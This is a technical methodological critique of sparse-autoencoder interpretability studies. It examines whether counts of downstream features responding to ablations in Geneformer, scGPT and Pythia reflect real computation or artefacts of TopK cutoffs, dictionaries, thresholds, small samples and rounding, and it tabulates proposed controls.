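The table shows an SAE with four features and a TopK rule that keeps two of them. An ablation in an earlier layer slightly lowers the scores of A, B and D. The last column shows the result under the ReLU rule, which keeps every positive score.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Change in coefficient, TopK | Change in coefficient, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
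| A | 5.00 | 4.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | 2.01 | 1.99 | −2.01 | −0.02 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| D | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0 | −0.05 |

B's score falls by only 0.02, but that puts it below C, so C replaces B in the selection. C's coefficient rises from 0 to 2 although its score hasn't changed. The coefficients of three features change by at least 0.1 under TopK, compared with one under ReLU.

Li measured how often this happens by ablating single features in Pythia models and comparing which features the next layer's SAE kept. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the set of kept features changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in coefficients. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one feature crossed zero in 69 per cent of cases, but such features accounted for only 5 per cent of the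 squared change. The ReLU SAEs also had a different training history, but the contrast follows from the activation rules, because a ReLU coefficient grows gradually from zero while a TopK coefficient jumps from zero to about the cutoff.

Whether a feature enters depends heavily on how close it already was to the cutoff. For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, Li tried to identify the entering features from partial information. Choosing the features with the largest predicted rise in score found 2.6 per cent of them, choosing those nearest the cutoff found 43 per cent, and combining the two kinds of information found 85 per cent.

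The entering features also have little effect on the output, at least on one task. When Li ablated features and measured the change in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, the entering features accounted for only 8 per cent of that change.

### How the cutoff could bend a reach curve

The number of features that cross the cutoff depends on how closely spaced the scores near it are. Li proves that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than the cutoff and by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one.

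Suppose an ablation moves scores by up to 0.05 at both layer 10 and layer 17. At layer 10, the scores near the cutoff are 0.2 apart, so no feature can enter or leave. At layer 17, they are 0.02 apart, so up to two features can enter and two others leave. The reach would be up to four features higher at layer 17, even though the ablation moves the scores by the same amount at both layers. If the scores were more crowded at layer 10 instead, the reach would fall with depth.

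The spacing between scores can also make the count fall when a change is diluted. If the residual stream doubles in length and all the scores double with it, the gaps between them double too, so a change that has kept its absolute size pushes fewer features across the cutoff. The decline then reflects real dilution in the model, but its steepness depends on the dictionary.

Li's results for Pythia-70M show that turnover at the cutoff varies with depth. The public SAEs for this model have the same dictionary size, k and training budget at each of these layers.

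| Layers | Ablations that changed the selection | Features entering per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 74% | 0.84 |
| 3 to 4 | 84% | 1.08 |
| 4 to 5 | 89% | 1.15 |

The last column comes from dividing Li's published totals, which also include interventions that only reduced a coefficient by 50 or 10 per cent. Its values rise by 38 per cent from the first pair to the last. In Geneformer, the number of features responding one layer after an ablation rises by a similar proportion, from about 200 for layer-0 sources to 279 for layer-15 sources. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies count different things in very different models. Later layers of Pythia might also respond more strongly, or their ablations might be larger. But using the same k and dictionary size doesn't guarantee the same turnover at every depth.

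Cutoff effects should be weaker in Kendiukhov's counts than in Li's, because Kendiukhov requires a consistent sign, which excludes a feature that enters the TopK selection in about as many cells as it leaves. The cutoff can also hide responses, as it does for feature D in the example, so it could bias the count in either direction. To measure the bias, Kendiukhov could calculate how much of each feature's average change comes from positions where the TopK rule selected it in both runs. If the depth pattern persisted at those positions alone, jumps at the cutoff couldn't be causing it.

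Li measured the turnover only across single layers. To predict effects two layers ahead in Pythia-70M, Li converted the predicted feature changes at layer 4 back into an activation and passed that on to layer 5. The median error was 88 to almost 100 per cent of the true change in layer 5's coefficients, which is little or no better than predicting no change. Using the exact coefficient changes at layer 4 instead of the predicted ones still gave an error of almost 100 per cent. Li reduced the error to 5 per cent by carrying the predicted change forward as an activation, without converting it into features.

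The conversion fails because it leaves out the change in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Anyone who chained these one-layer predictions into a reach curve could mistake this loss for attenuation. Kendiukhov avoided this by running the actual model through all the later layers.

### Counting one direction several times

Suppose a source direction passes through five layers without changing, and each layer's SAE has one feature for it. Ablating the source changes five features, although they all represent the same direction. The total reach is 5, and the reach per layer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the third layer's SAE divides the direction among three features, the reach per layer becomes 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, with a peak that comes entirely from the dictionary.

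This kind of repetition inflates totals over many layers, such as the average of 2,459 edges for layer-0 features in Geneformer. It doesn't necessarily inflate the count at any one layer, but it can produce a plateau without any later computation.

Feature dictionaries often divide the same information differently. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-70M, starting from different random seeds, and tried to rebuild each feature direction in one SAE from the directions in another. One direction was enough for 20 per cent of them, 51 per cent needed a combination, and the rest had no close match even with 32 directions. Among those that could be rebuilt, the median number needed was five. A direction that stays the same across layers could therefore change the activations of several features in a later layer's dictionary, and the number of features could differ from layer to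 layer.

This also weakens Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer rebuilds its biological features at every layer. Kendiukhov infers this because only 2 to 3 per cent of features match a feature in the adjacent layer, and the few layer-0 features that persist over several layers rarely have biological annotations. But two SAEs trained on the same layer can also have few features in common. In Li's experiment, only 19.8 per cent of features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) in an SAE trained from another seed.

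The match rate also depends on the amount of training data. When Li trained SAEs on repeated passes over 12,288 activations, the rate fell to 0.004 per cent. Kendiukhov used a million activations per layer and five passes, which lies between Li's small sample and the full training run of 200 million. Training two SAEs on the same Geneformer layer would provide the missing baseline. If only 2 or 3 per cent of their features matched too, the low match rate between layers would be no evidence that the model rebuilds its features.

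Almost every feature is strongly co-active with some feature in the source layer, meaning that the two features are active at the same positions more often than chance would predict. Co-activity is therefore weak evidence for the edges in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Kendiukhov offers it as another reason to trust them, reporting that between 91 and 95 per cent of the features that respond to ablations meet this condition.

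| Layers | Live features that are strongly co-active | Responding features that are strongly co-active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The middle column divides the published number of co-active features by the number of live features in the later layer. This means the responding features are no more likely than other features to be co-active, so the overlap doesn't validate the edges. The overlap also can't show which responding features are copies of the source.

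### Dictionaries that remove or merge the copies

One way to avoid repeated counting is to remove whatever an earlier layer already predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, first fit a formula that predicts a later activation from an earlier one:

predicted later activation = A × earlier activation + c

Here A is a matrix and c a fixed vector. They then train the later SAE only on the difference between the actual activation and this prediction. If the prediction captures the carried copy of a change, the change doesn't show up as a new set of responding features.

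The researchers applied the method to layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 features per layer. It made the learned directions modestly less redundant. At k = 80, the average similarity between a direction and its closest counterpart was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. This average doesn't show how many features are copies.

A second test replaced the activations at four layers with their SAE reconstructions, both separately and all together. With ordinary SAEs, the joint replacement did much less damage than the sum of the separate ones, especially at low k. With residualised SAEs, the joint damage was closer to the sum when k was 80 or more. We would expect both results if ordinary SAEs at different layers lose some of the same information. But damage can also level off once a model's predictions are already poor, so the result for ordinary SAEs alone doesn't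 prove that their losses overlap.

A reach count with these SAEs would leave out more than the untouched copy. If the layers in between consistently rotate a direction the same way, the matrix A can learn that rotation, and the count will leave out its effects too. The count would mostly measure responses that a single linear formula can't predict, so it might miss some genuine computation.

Another approach is to learn dictionaries whose features correspond more clearly between layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict which features the next layer will have. They start with the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output, and work backwards. In eight language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, this method's features corresponded more closely between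 adjacent layers than those of the other methods tested. The researchers caution that this is partly because the training objective rewards such correspondence.

Kaneko and colleagues measure the correspondence by multiplying the next layer's encoder weights by the current layer's decoder directions. For ordinary SAEs, each entry in the resulting matrix is how much a carried copy of one feature would change another feature's score, per unit of the first feature's coefficient. If an entry is 0.5 and the ablated coefficient is 3, losing the copy lowers that score by 1.5. They use the matrix only for adjacent layers, but the same multiplication works for layers 0 and 17.

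Kendiukhov could use it to calculate a reach curve for the carried copy alone, without running the layers in between. He would have to add these changes to the ordinary scores, apply the TopK rule again and, for Geneformer, account for how the stream is rescaled. If this curve had the same plateau and decline as the measured one, the dictionaries and the copy would be enough to explain both.

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders merge copies directly. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers at once, and each feature has a separate direction for each layer. In the example with five layers, the carried direction could therefore be a single feature instead of five. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the MLPs. Each of its features takes its coefficient from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later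 one:

predicted MLP output at layer l = sum over layers s up to l of (decoder from s to l × features at s)

If several MLPs repeat or reinforce the same information, one feature can represent all of their contributions.

A crosscoder can represent a direction found at several layers as one feature, which avoids counting it twice. It can do this whether the residual stream merely carries the direction forward or a later layer computes it again, because the feature would be active at the same tokens in either case. The merged feature therefore can't show why an intervention's effect lasted.

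A shared dictionary also doesn't guarantee that a feature will stay active from layer to layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the activations of every layer. For a given token, many features were active at only one layer, although the team had expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on. Simple copying therefore can't explain everything that separate SAEs represent at successive layers.

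### Dictionaries of different quality

The Geneformer SAEs reconstruct late layers less well than early ones. According to Kendiukhov's atlas, they explain 85.3 per cent of the variance at layer 4 and 76.8 per cent at layer 17. If the number of responding features fell in proportion, it would drop by about 10 per cent, far less than the fall from about 200 to 58 for layer-0 ablations. Poorer reconstruction also can't explain why the study's highest counts, for ablations at layer 15, occur at the two layers that the SAEs reconstruct worst.

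scGPT points the same way. Its SAEs explain the least variance at layer 7, with 85.7 per cent, and then improve to 88.6 per cent at layer 11. The number of features responding to layer-0 ablations nevertheless falls over those layers.

But explained variance doesn't fully show how well a dictionary represents a change. In Li's five TopK pairs, the later SAEs explained between 84 and 94 per cent of the variance in ordinary activations. But when an ablation changed which features the SAE selected, the change rebuilt from those features was typically 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the real one, and its cosine similarity to the real one was only 0.27 to 0.50. Poduval and colleagues found that their SAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the original activation. Geneformer's layers could therefore differ only slightly in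 explained variance but more in how their SAEs represent an ablation's effects.

### Changing the dictionary or the cells

The counts depend partly on the SAEs' training data. Kendiukhov tested a second set of SAEs that had the same design as the first, but half of their training data came from immune, kidney and lung cells. With these SAEs, most counts were about a fifth higher, but the count from layer 11 to layer 17 was 8 per cent lower.

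The decline for early sources is almost the same with the new SAEs. For layer-0 sources, the counts at layers 5 and 17 rise by nearly the same percentage, so their ratio barely changes. Comparisons between source layers change more. With the original SAEs, layer-11 ablations affect 145 features at layer 17, 2.3 times as many as the 62 affected by layer-5 ablations. With the new SAEs, the published ratios imply counts of about 133 and 74, or 1.8 times as many.

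Replacing the dictionaries also changed the source features, because Kendiukhov selected them from the new dictionaries. An experiment that subtracted the same vectors from the stream and changed only the SAEs at later layers would isolate the effect of measurement. The test also kept the dictionary size and the TopK rule fixed, so it doesn't show how a larger k or a ReLU rule would affect the curve.

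Other properties of the edges depended more on the dictionary. With the original SAEs, 52.9 per cent of edges between annotated features connected two features that shared a biological annotation. Switching to the new SAEs, with the same model and cells, raised this to 68.8 per cent. When Kendiukhov kept the new SAEs and changed the input cells, it was 68.5 per cent.

The number of edges, by contrast, depended strongly on which cells were used. Replacing K562 cells with cells from 88 types reduced the average from 236 to 75 edges per feature between layers 0 and 5. The average absolute Cohen's d fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

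Kendiukhov suggests that the features were less relevant to the new cells because they were chosen using annotations derived from K562 data. Another possible reason is that the 200 cells came from 88 types. An ablation might have a clear effect in kidney cells and little or none in immune or lung cells, so fewer features would respond consistently. Using 200 cells of one type other than K562 would separate these explanations.

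Because the reduction varied between threefold and fivefold across pairs of layers, changing the cells could make the decline with depth steeper or shallower by a factor of up to about 1.7. The exact effect depends on the values for each pair, most of which appear only in a graph.

In an earlier experiment, Kendiukhov measured the effects of ablations without using any later dictionary, by ablating 50 layer-11 features and recording the change in Geneformer's output scores. For the median feature, the scores of genes linked to its annotation changed 2.36 times as much as those of other genes. The ablations therefore have specific effects that later SAEs can't have created. Repeating the experiment at layers 0, 5 and 15 would show how the effect on the output varies with source depth, but not how many internal features respond between the source layer and the output.

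### SAEs trained on untrained networks

An SAE can find features that seem meaningful even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). The features were about as easy to interpret, by an automated measure, as those from trained models. Some of the structure in these features presumably comes from the input, because the same words still produce similar activations in a random network.

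No one appears to have published a reach curve for an untrained transformer, although it would be a useful baseline. Even with random weights, the residual stream carries a change forward, and Everett's calculations suggest that the short paths would dominate. Features in later SAEs should therefore respond to an ablation even before the model has learned to use the information. In a post-norm model, the rescaling after each addition would shrink the change as it moves forward, so fewer features might cross the cutoff in later layers.

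For Geneformer, the baseline would require giving the model random weights, training new SAEs on every layer with the same recipe, and repeating the ablations on the same cells. The ablations would have to be the same size as those in the trained model, since a feature's typical coefficient could be very different in the random one. If about 200 features still responded for several layers and the number then fell, the architecture and the dictionaries would be enough to produce that pattern. If only the trained model showed the rise after layer 15, the rise would be much stronger evidence that training had coupled its last layers.

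## Could the intervention, the threshold or the sample create the depth pattern?

Even with a perfect feature dictionary, the depth pattern in Geneformer could come from the way Kendiukhov ablated features and counted edges. Ablations may be stronger at some source layers than at others, and the cutoff for counting an effect as an edge may exaggerate a small difference. Computational errors or a small sample of cells can also produce spurious edges. The published numbers limit some of these possibilities, and a few extra runs would test most of the others.

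### How much does an ablation remove?

An ablation makes a larger change when the feature is strongly active or active at many tokens. In a cell with 2,000 tokens, ablating a feature active at 0.1 per cent of them changes two vectors, while ablating one active at 10 per cent changes 200. If all the coefficients are equal, the second change has ten times the norm of the first over the whole cell.

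Rare features may also be missing from some cells, but this hardly affects the 120 selected features in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Running each of 200 cells once normally and once with each of 30 features ablated takes 6,200 runs per source layer. The paper lists 6,200 runs for layers 5, 11 and 15, and 6,176 for layer 0. The 24 missing runs are probably cases where the feature wasn't active in the cell, so nearly all the selected features must have been active in nearly every cell. The exhaustive study of layer 5 includes much rarer features, and some of its weakly connected features may simply be seldom active. Plotting each feature's number of edges against its activation frequency would show how closely the two are related.

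The strength of an ablation affects these counts less than one might expect, because Cohen's d stays the same if later layers respond in proportion to a larger ablation. Larger ablations can still raise the count by pushing more features across the TopK cutoff or out of an activation plateau. When an experiment measures the size of a change, as with layer skipping, the strength of the intervention directly affects the result.

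The usual correction is to give every intervention the same length relative to the residual stream. If the stream has length 40 at layer 0 and 100 at layer 15, a change of 2 per cent has length 0.8 at layer 0 and 2 at layer 15. But fixing the relative length in every cell also removes the natural variation in the coefficients, and removing it would raise d for the features that vary most. A better test of whether size explains the depth pattern would be to multiply all ablations at a source layer by one factor, chosen so that the average relative size is the same at every source layer. Neither of Kendiukhov's papers reports the size of the ablations, so we don't know how large these factors would be.

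A longer change doesn't always have a larger effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one feature barely altered the probability of "Turkish". Ablating another made a change only a quarter as long but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the results, so it shows only that this can happen.

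### How many features would respond to a random change?

Matching the size of the interventions doesn't show how many downstream features would respond to any disturbance. In Geneformer, one layer-16 feature changed after 93 of the 120 ablations. The ablated features represent very different biological processes, so this feature may respond to almost anything.

A good control would keep the ablated feature's coefficients and replace only its direction:

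d = −(coefficient) × (random direction of the same length as the decoder direction)

The random change occurs at the same tokens as the real one, with the same size and the same variation between cells. The variation has to match because a random vector of constant length might produce very regular responses, and that regularity alone could give it more edges than the real feature.

Suppose random changes at layer 0 affected 100 features one layer later, and random changes at layer 15 affected 179. The measured counts for the learned directions are about 200 and 279, which would be about 100 more than random at both depths. The higher count after layer 15 would then arise because the late layers or their dictionaries are more sensitive to any disturbance. If random changes affected only 20 features at either depth, the difference between depths would be specific to the learned features.

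*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) ran a similar control for effects on a model's output. It used gradients to estimate how strongly each of 16,384 SAE features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B affects the output, and 328 passed the cutoff. With random decoder directions in place of the learned ones, 225 still passed. More than two-thirds of the count therefore didn't depend on the learned directions, probably because a large coefficient can carry a feature past the cutoff whatever its direction. This shows that a count can be high for reasons unrelated to what the features represent, though it doesn't show that reach would behave the same way.

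Random directions can also be too easy a baseline, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used average differences between randomly paired prompts, which reflect this uneven variation. For Geneformer, the equivalent baseline would be differences between randomly paired cells.

### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation can also produce an activation that never occurs in the model's ordinary use. If a feature's coefficient is always between 2 and 4 in K562 cells, a coefficient of zero is abnormal, and the later layers' response may reveal little about the feature's usual role. This is a real risk for the selected features, which seem to be active in nearly every cell. The problem could create a depth pattern if ablations at some layers moved the stream further outside its normal range than ablations at others.

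Guo and colleagues prove that ordinary activations can't in general determine the effect of such a change. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is 0 on every natural prompt. One model outputs the first number, and another outputs the first number plus five times the second. Their outputs match on every natural prompt, but adding 1 to the second number raises the second model's output by 5 and leaves the first model's unchanged.

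In the experiments, almost the entire length of a typical steering change lay outside the directions along which the observed activations varied. But each group contained at most 11 prompts, which can vary along at most 10 independent directions, and almost any change would lie mostly outside so few directions. The result therefore doesn't show that the changed activations were abnormal for the model. A handful of prompts can establish little about an intervention.

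A gentler intervention would set the coefficient to its average, or to its value in another cell, but Kendiukhov's statistic, d, could then miss real effects. Suppose the coefficients in three cells are 2, 3 and 4. Setting them all to 3 changes them by +1, 0 and −1. A downstream feature that responds in proportion has an average change of zero, so its d is zero and the feature doesn't get an edge. The analysis would instead have to measure how closely the response follows the change at the source from cell to cell.

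The choice of intervention can affect the results considerably, and a ranking that holds for one kind may not hold for another. Sarkar and Deka compared their gradient scores with three kinds of intervention. The rank correlation was 0.84 for activation patching, 0.36 for setting features to zero and 0.19 for setting them to their average, which was not significantly different from zero. The exact gap is uncertain because the p-value of 0.01 for the 0.36 correlation implies a sample of only about 50 features.

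### How the cutoff shapes the curve

An edge needs an absolute d above 0.5 and the same sign in more than 70 per cent of cells. Kendiukhov calls these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" but expects other values to give similar conclusions. The paper doesn't report counts at other thresholds.

The published distribution of d suggests that the threshold could matter a great deal. If every d halved between two layers, only the edges that started above 1 would still exceed the threshold of 0.5. Leaving aside the sign rule, the share of edges still counted would therefore equal the share that started above 1.

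| Model and cells | Edges with an absolute d above 1 |
|---|---|
| scGPT, cells from several tissues | 65.2% |
| Geneformer, K562 cells | 41.4% |
| Geneformer, cells from several tissues | 10.4% |

The same weakening would thus reduce the count by about a third in scGPT and by nine-tenths in Geneformer with mixed cells. This could partly explain why scGPT's curve looks flatter. For layer-0 ablations in scGPT, the count at the last layer is still between 65 and 74 per cent of its earlier plateau, while in Geneformer with K562 cells it falls to about 29 per cent. Effects in scGPT may fade just as much, but from a level further above the cutoff. (scGPT also has fewer layers for them to cross.)

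These shares pool all layers and come from the published graphs, which lack many edges. If Kendiukhov kept only the strongest edges, the true shares above 1 are lower. The distribution of d for each pair of layers would be more informative than any single cutoff.

Sarkar and Deka did test several cutoffs, but for a different question. They compared the number of influential features in their largest and smallest dictionaries. The largest had 4.35 times as many as the smallest at their chosen cutoff, and 21 times as many at a tenth of that cutoff. They report that this result failed their robustness test, under a rule they had set in advance.

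### How many edges could 20 cells produce by chance?

The exhaustive study of layer 5 used only 20 cells. Suppose an ablation strengthens some downstream feature in half of all K562 cells and weakens it in the other half by the same amount. The feature has no consistent response, but a sample of 20 cells may by chance include more cells from one half than the other, making the response look consistent.

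Statisticians judge such leanings by t, which is d multiplied by the square root of the number of cells:

t = d × √n

| | 20 cells | 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute t at the cutoff | 2.24 | 7.07 |
| Chance that an inconsistent feature exceeds it | about 3.75% | less than one in a billion |
| Expected number among 4,608 features | up to about 170 | practically none |
| Cells that must have the same sign | at least 15 | at least 141 |

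These figures assume that the changes in different cells are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and that the denominator of d is the standard deviation of the changes. The estimate of 170 also assumes that none of the 4,608 features responds consistently. The estimate leaves out the sign rule, which would remove about half of the chance edges under the same assumptions.

Kendiukhov found about 171 edges per feature at layer 6, 109 at layer 11 and 63 at layer 17. Chance alone could produce almost exactly the layer 6 count before the sign rule is applied. That estimate is higher than the counts at layers 11 and 17, and even half of it is higher than the count at layer 17, so chance must produce fewer edges at those layers than estimated. One likely reason is that features can't pass the sign rule if the TopK rule leaves them at zero in too many cells.

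The small sample is unlikely to explain the decline. With 200 cells, chance edges are practically impossible, yet the edge count for the 30 selected features at layer 5 still fell from 191 at layer 6 to 62 at layer 17.

Chance edges could hide part of the decline. If 40 edges at each layer came from chance, the remaining counts would be 131, 69 and 23, a 5.7-fold decline instead of a 2.7-fold one. Chance edges could make the decline steeper only if later layers had fewer features that respond inconsistently, and so fewer that could pass by luck.

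Small samples also put some features on the wrong side of the cutoff. With 20 cells, a feature whose true d is 0.4 will appear to exceed 0.5 about a third of the time, and one whose true d is 0.6 will often appear to fall below it. More features probably lie just below the cutoff than just above it, in which case these errors raise the count.

Kendiukhov used the same 20 cells for all 4,065 source features, so the large number of features doesn't make up for the small sample of cells. If a downstream feature happens to respond mostly in one direction in those cells, it may gain edges from many sources. Repeating the experiment with another 20 cells would be a good check, since most real edges should appear again and most chance edges should not.

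### A validation that almost any result would pass

The overlap with co-activation doesn't validate the edges in *Causal Circuit Tracing*, because nearly all features are co-active. At layer 5, 1,113 features responded to the ablations, and about 1,008 of them were co-active. A random selection of 1,113 from the whole dictionary would include about 991 co-active features, give or take 10. At layer 11, the observed and expected numbers are both about 944. Even a perfect overlap would have exceeded chance by only 5 to 11 percentage points, so this test could not have provided much support for the edges.

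The co-activation analysis also used entirely different source features from the ones Kendiukhov ablated. It shows that a downstream feature tends to be active along with some feature in the source layer, but not necessarily with an ablated one. A better test would check whether each ablated feature's co-activation with a downstream feature predicts the size of d for that pair.

Even that might not work well, because features can be active together without affecting one another. Guo and colleagues tested how well statistics from ordinary activations predict the effects of interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear probes, which predict the model's output from a feature's activation. For single-feature ablations that had some effect, the probes predicted its direction correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for gradients. The probes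 scored below 50 per cent partly because they used only the last token. Many features were never active there, so the probes predicted no effect, which the researchers counted as wrong.

Kendiukhov's use of biological annotations has a similar gap. In Geneformer, 52.9 per cent of edges connect features that share at least one annotation. Kendiukhov calls this far above chance but doesn't calculate the chance rate. Kendiukhov chose the source features for their rich annotations, and some pairs share more than 100, so many pairs could share one by chance. Shuffling the downstream features within each layer and recalculating the percentage would give the chance rate.

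The paper also compares its edges with experiments that suppressed genes in real cells. The edges predicted the direction of the response correctly 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is weak evidence that the model has learned how genes affect one another, but it doesn't test the reach counts, because an edge can describe Geneformer correctly even when Geneformer is wrong about biology.

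### Do gradient scores confirm the decline?

Sarkar and Deka report a steep change with depth in Gemma 2 2B, which might seem to support the idea that early features reach further. Their score for a feature is

score = average of |coefficient × rate at which the output changes with the coefficient|

The score a feature needed to rank in the top 2 per cent was calculated at eight layers from 1 to 23. It was 0.000227 at layer 1 and about 20 times lower, 0.0000113, at layer 23.

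This score measures a feature's influence on the output, not how many later features it changes. An early feature that changes 300 later ones scores zero if their effects on the output cancel. A feature in the last layer can score high although it has no later features to change.

Influence on the output doesn't consistently rise or fall with depth either. In the same model, Cho and colleagues found that late ablations lowered the score of a feature's own word much more than early ones did. Sarkar and Deka chose different features and measured the whole output instead of one word, so both results can be correct.

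Their data also show how the choice of cutoff can create or remove a pattern. They counted the top 2 per cent of features separately at each layer, which gives 328 at every layer by definition. With the cutoff from layer 1 applied everywhere, far fewer features would pass at layer 23. The same scores would then show a steep decline instead of a flat line. (A caption in the paper warns that a fixed cutoff would count too many late features, but falling scores imply the opposite.)

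Gradients can still be useful for predicting effects on the output. Guo and colleagues found that they predicted the effects of small steering interventions almost exactly. When the steering was five times as strong as a feature's highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. To predict reach, researchers would have to calculate the gradient of each later feature's score instead of the gradient of the output, and then account for the jumps that the TopK rule causes.

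### Rounding errors and a run with no ablation

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make two runs differ slightly. Jaca and colleagues reached this limit with their smallest initial changes, where the change at later layers stopped shrinking. They used the 16-bit format FP16, in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.000488 apart, and the smallest change they could observe was about that size.

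Rounding can therefore make an effect seem to persist. A change might have almost disappeared by layer 20, while the difference between the runs stays at the level set by rounding. This level can rise with depth, because the gaps between neighbouring FP16 values grow with the values themselves. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.008. If the values in the residual stream grow towards the end of the network, so does the smallest difference that researchers can measure reliably.

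Rounding would affect a count of features differently. Its errors should be positive about as often as negative, so with 200 cells they would rarely produce edges. They could still hide weak but regular responses at distant layers, making the count fall too quickly. Kendiukhov doesn't state the precision used in either paper, but both studies used PyTorch, which defaults to 32-bit numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, the gaps between these numbers are only about 0.00000006, so rounding is probably not a serious problem in these studies.

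A consistent difference between the two runs would be a more serious problem. For scGPT, Kendiukhov made the ordinary run with the model's own code but passed the ablated activations through the remaining layers in a separate loop. The exhaustive Geneformer study compares each ablated run with a stored result. If the two procedures introduce even a slight numerical difference, it becomes part of every measured effect. Because d is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, an error with a mean of 0.00002 and a standard deviation of 0.00001 has a d of 2, well above the cutoff.

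The simplest check is to run the procedure without ablating anything. Both runs should then produce identical activations, and the number of edges should be zero at every layer. Kendiukhov doesn't report such a run in either paper or in the first paper's supplement. The code for both studies is public, so this control would be easy to add.

The published ranges already limit how many edges a consistent error could have added in Geneformer. Such an error would affect every ablated run, so even the source feature with the fewest edges should have the extra ones, unless its real effects cancelled them.

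| Source layer | Average edges per later layer | Edges per later layer for the least connected feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 22 |
| 5 | 116 | 44 |
| 11 | 172 | 54 |
| 15 | 307 | 40 |

If all the edges in the last column were errors, the averages would fall to about 120, 70, 120 and 270. Layer 15 would still have by far the most edges per later layer. The exhaustive study gives further evidence that the problem is limited, since eight of its features have no edges at all. This would be surprising if every run contained a consistent error, unless the code skipped those features because they weren't active in any of the 20 cells.

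### Controls and who has run them

| Possible artefact | Control | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations differ in size between layers | Match the average size relative to the stream | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the activation's length fixed in language models; neither Geneformer study reports a match |
| Some features respond to any disturbance | Keep the coefficients but use random directions | Sarkar and Deka, for effects on the output; not reported for Geneformer |
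| Activations leave their normal range | Insert a coefficient from another cell, and measure how closely responses follow it | Janiak and colleagues moved activations towards those of other prompts; not reported for Geneformer |
| The cutoff exaggerates or hides a decline | Show the distribution of d for each pair of layers | Not reported |
| Twenty cells produce edges by chance | Repeat with other cells | Kendiukhov used 200 cells, but for only 30 features per source layer |
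| Co-activation is too common to validate edges | Test whether it predicts d for the same pairs | Not reported |
| Shared annotations are common by chance | Shuffle the downstream features within each layer | Not reported |
| Rounding or code differences create effects | Run the procedure with no ablation, and repeat it at higher precision | Jaca and colleagues measured the rounding limit in a language model; neither check reported for Geneformer |
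| The SAEs create the pattern | Ablate the same vectors but change the later SAEs | Kendiukhov changed the SAEs, but the ablated features changed too |
| The pattern doesn't depend on training | Repeat everything in a model with random weights | Not reported |
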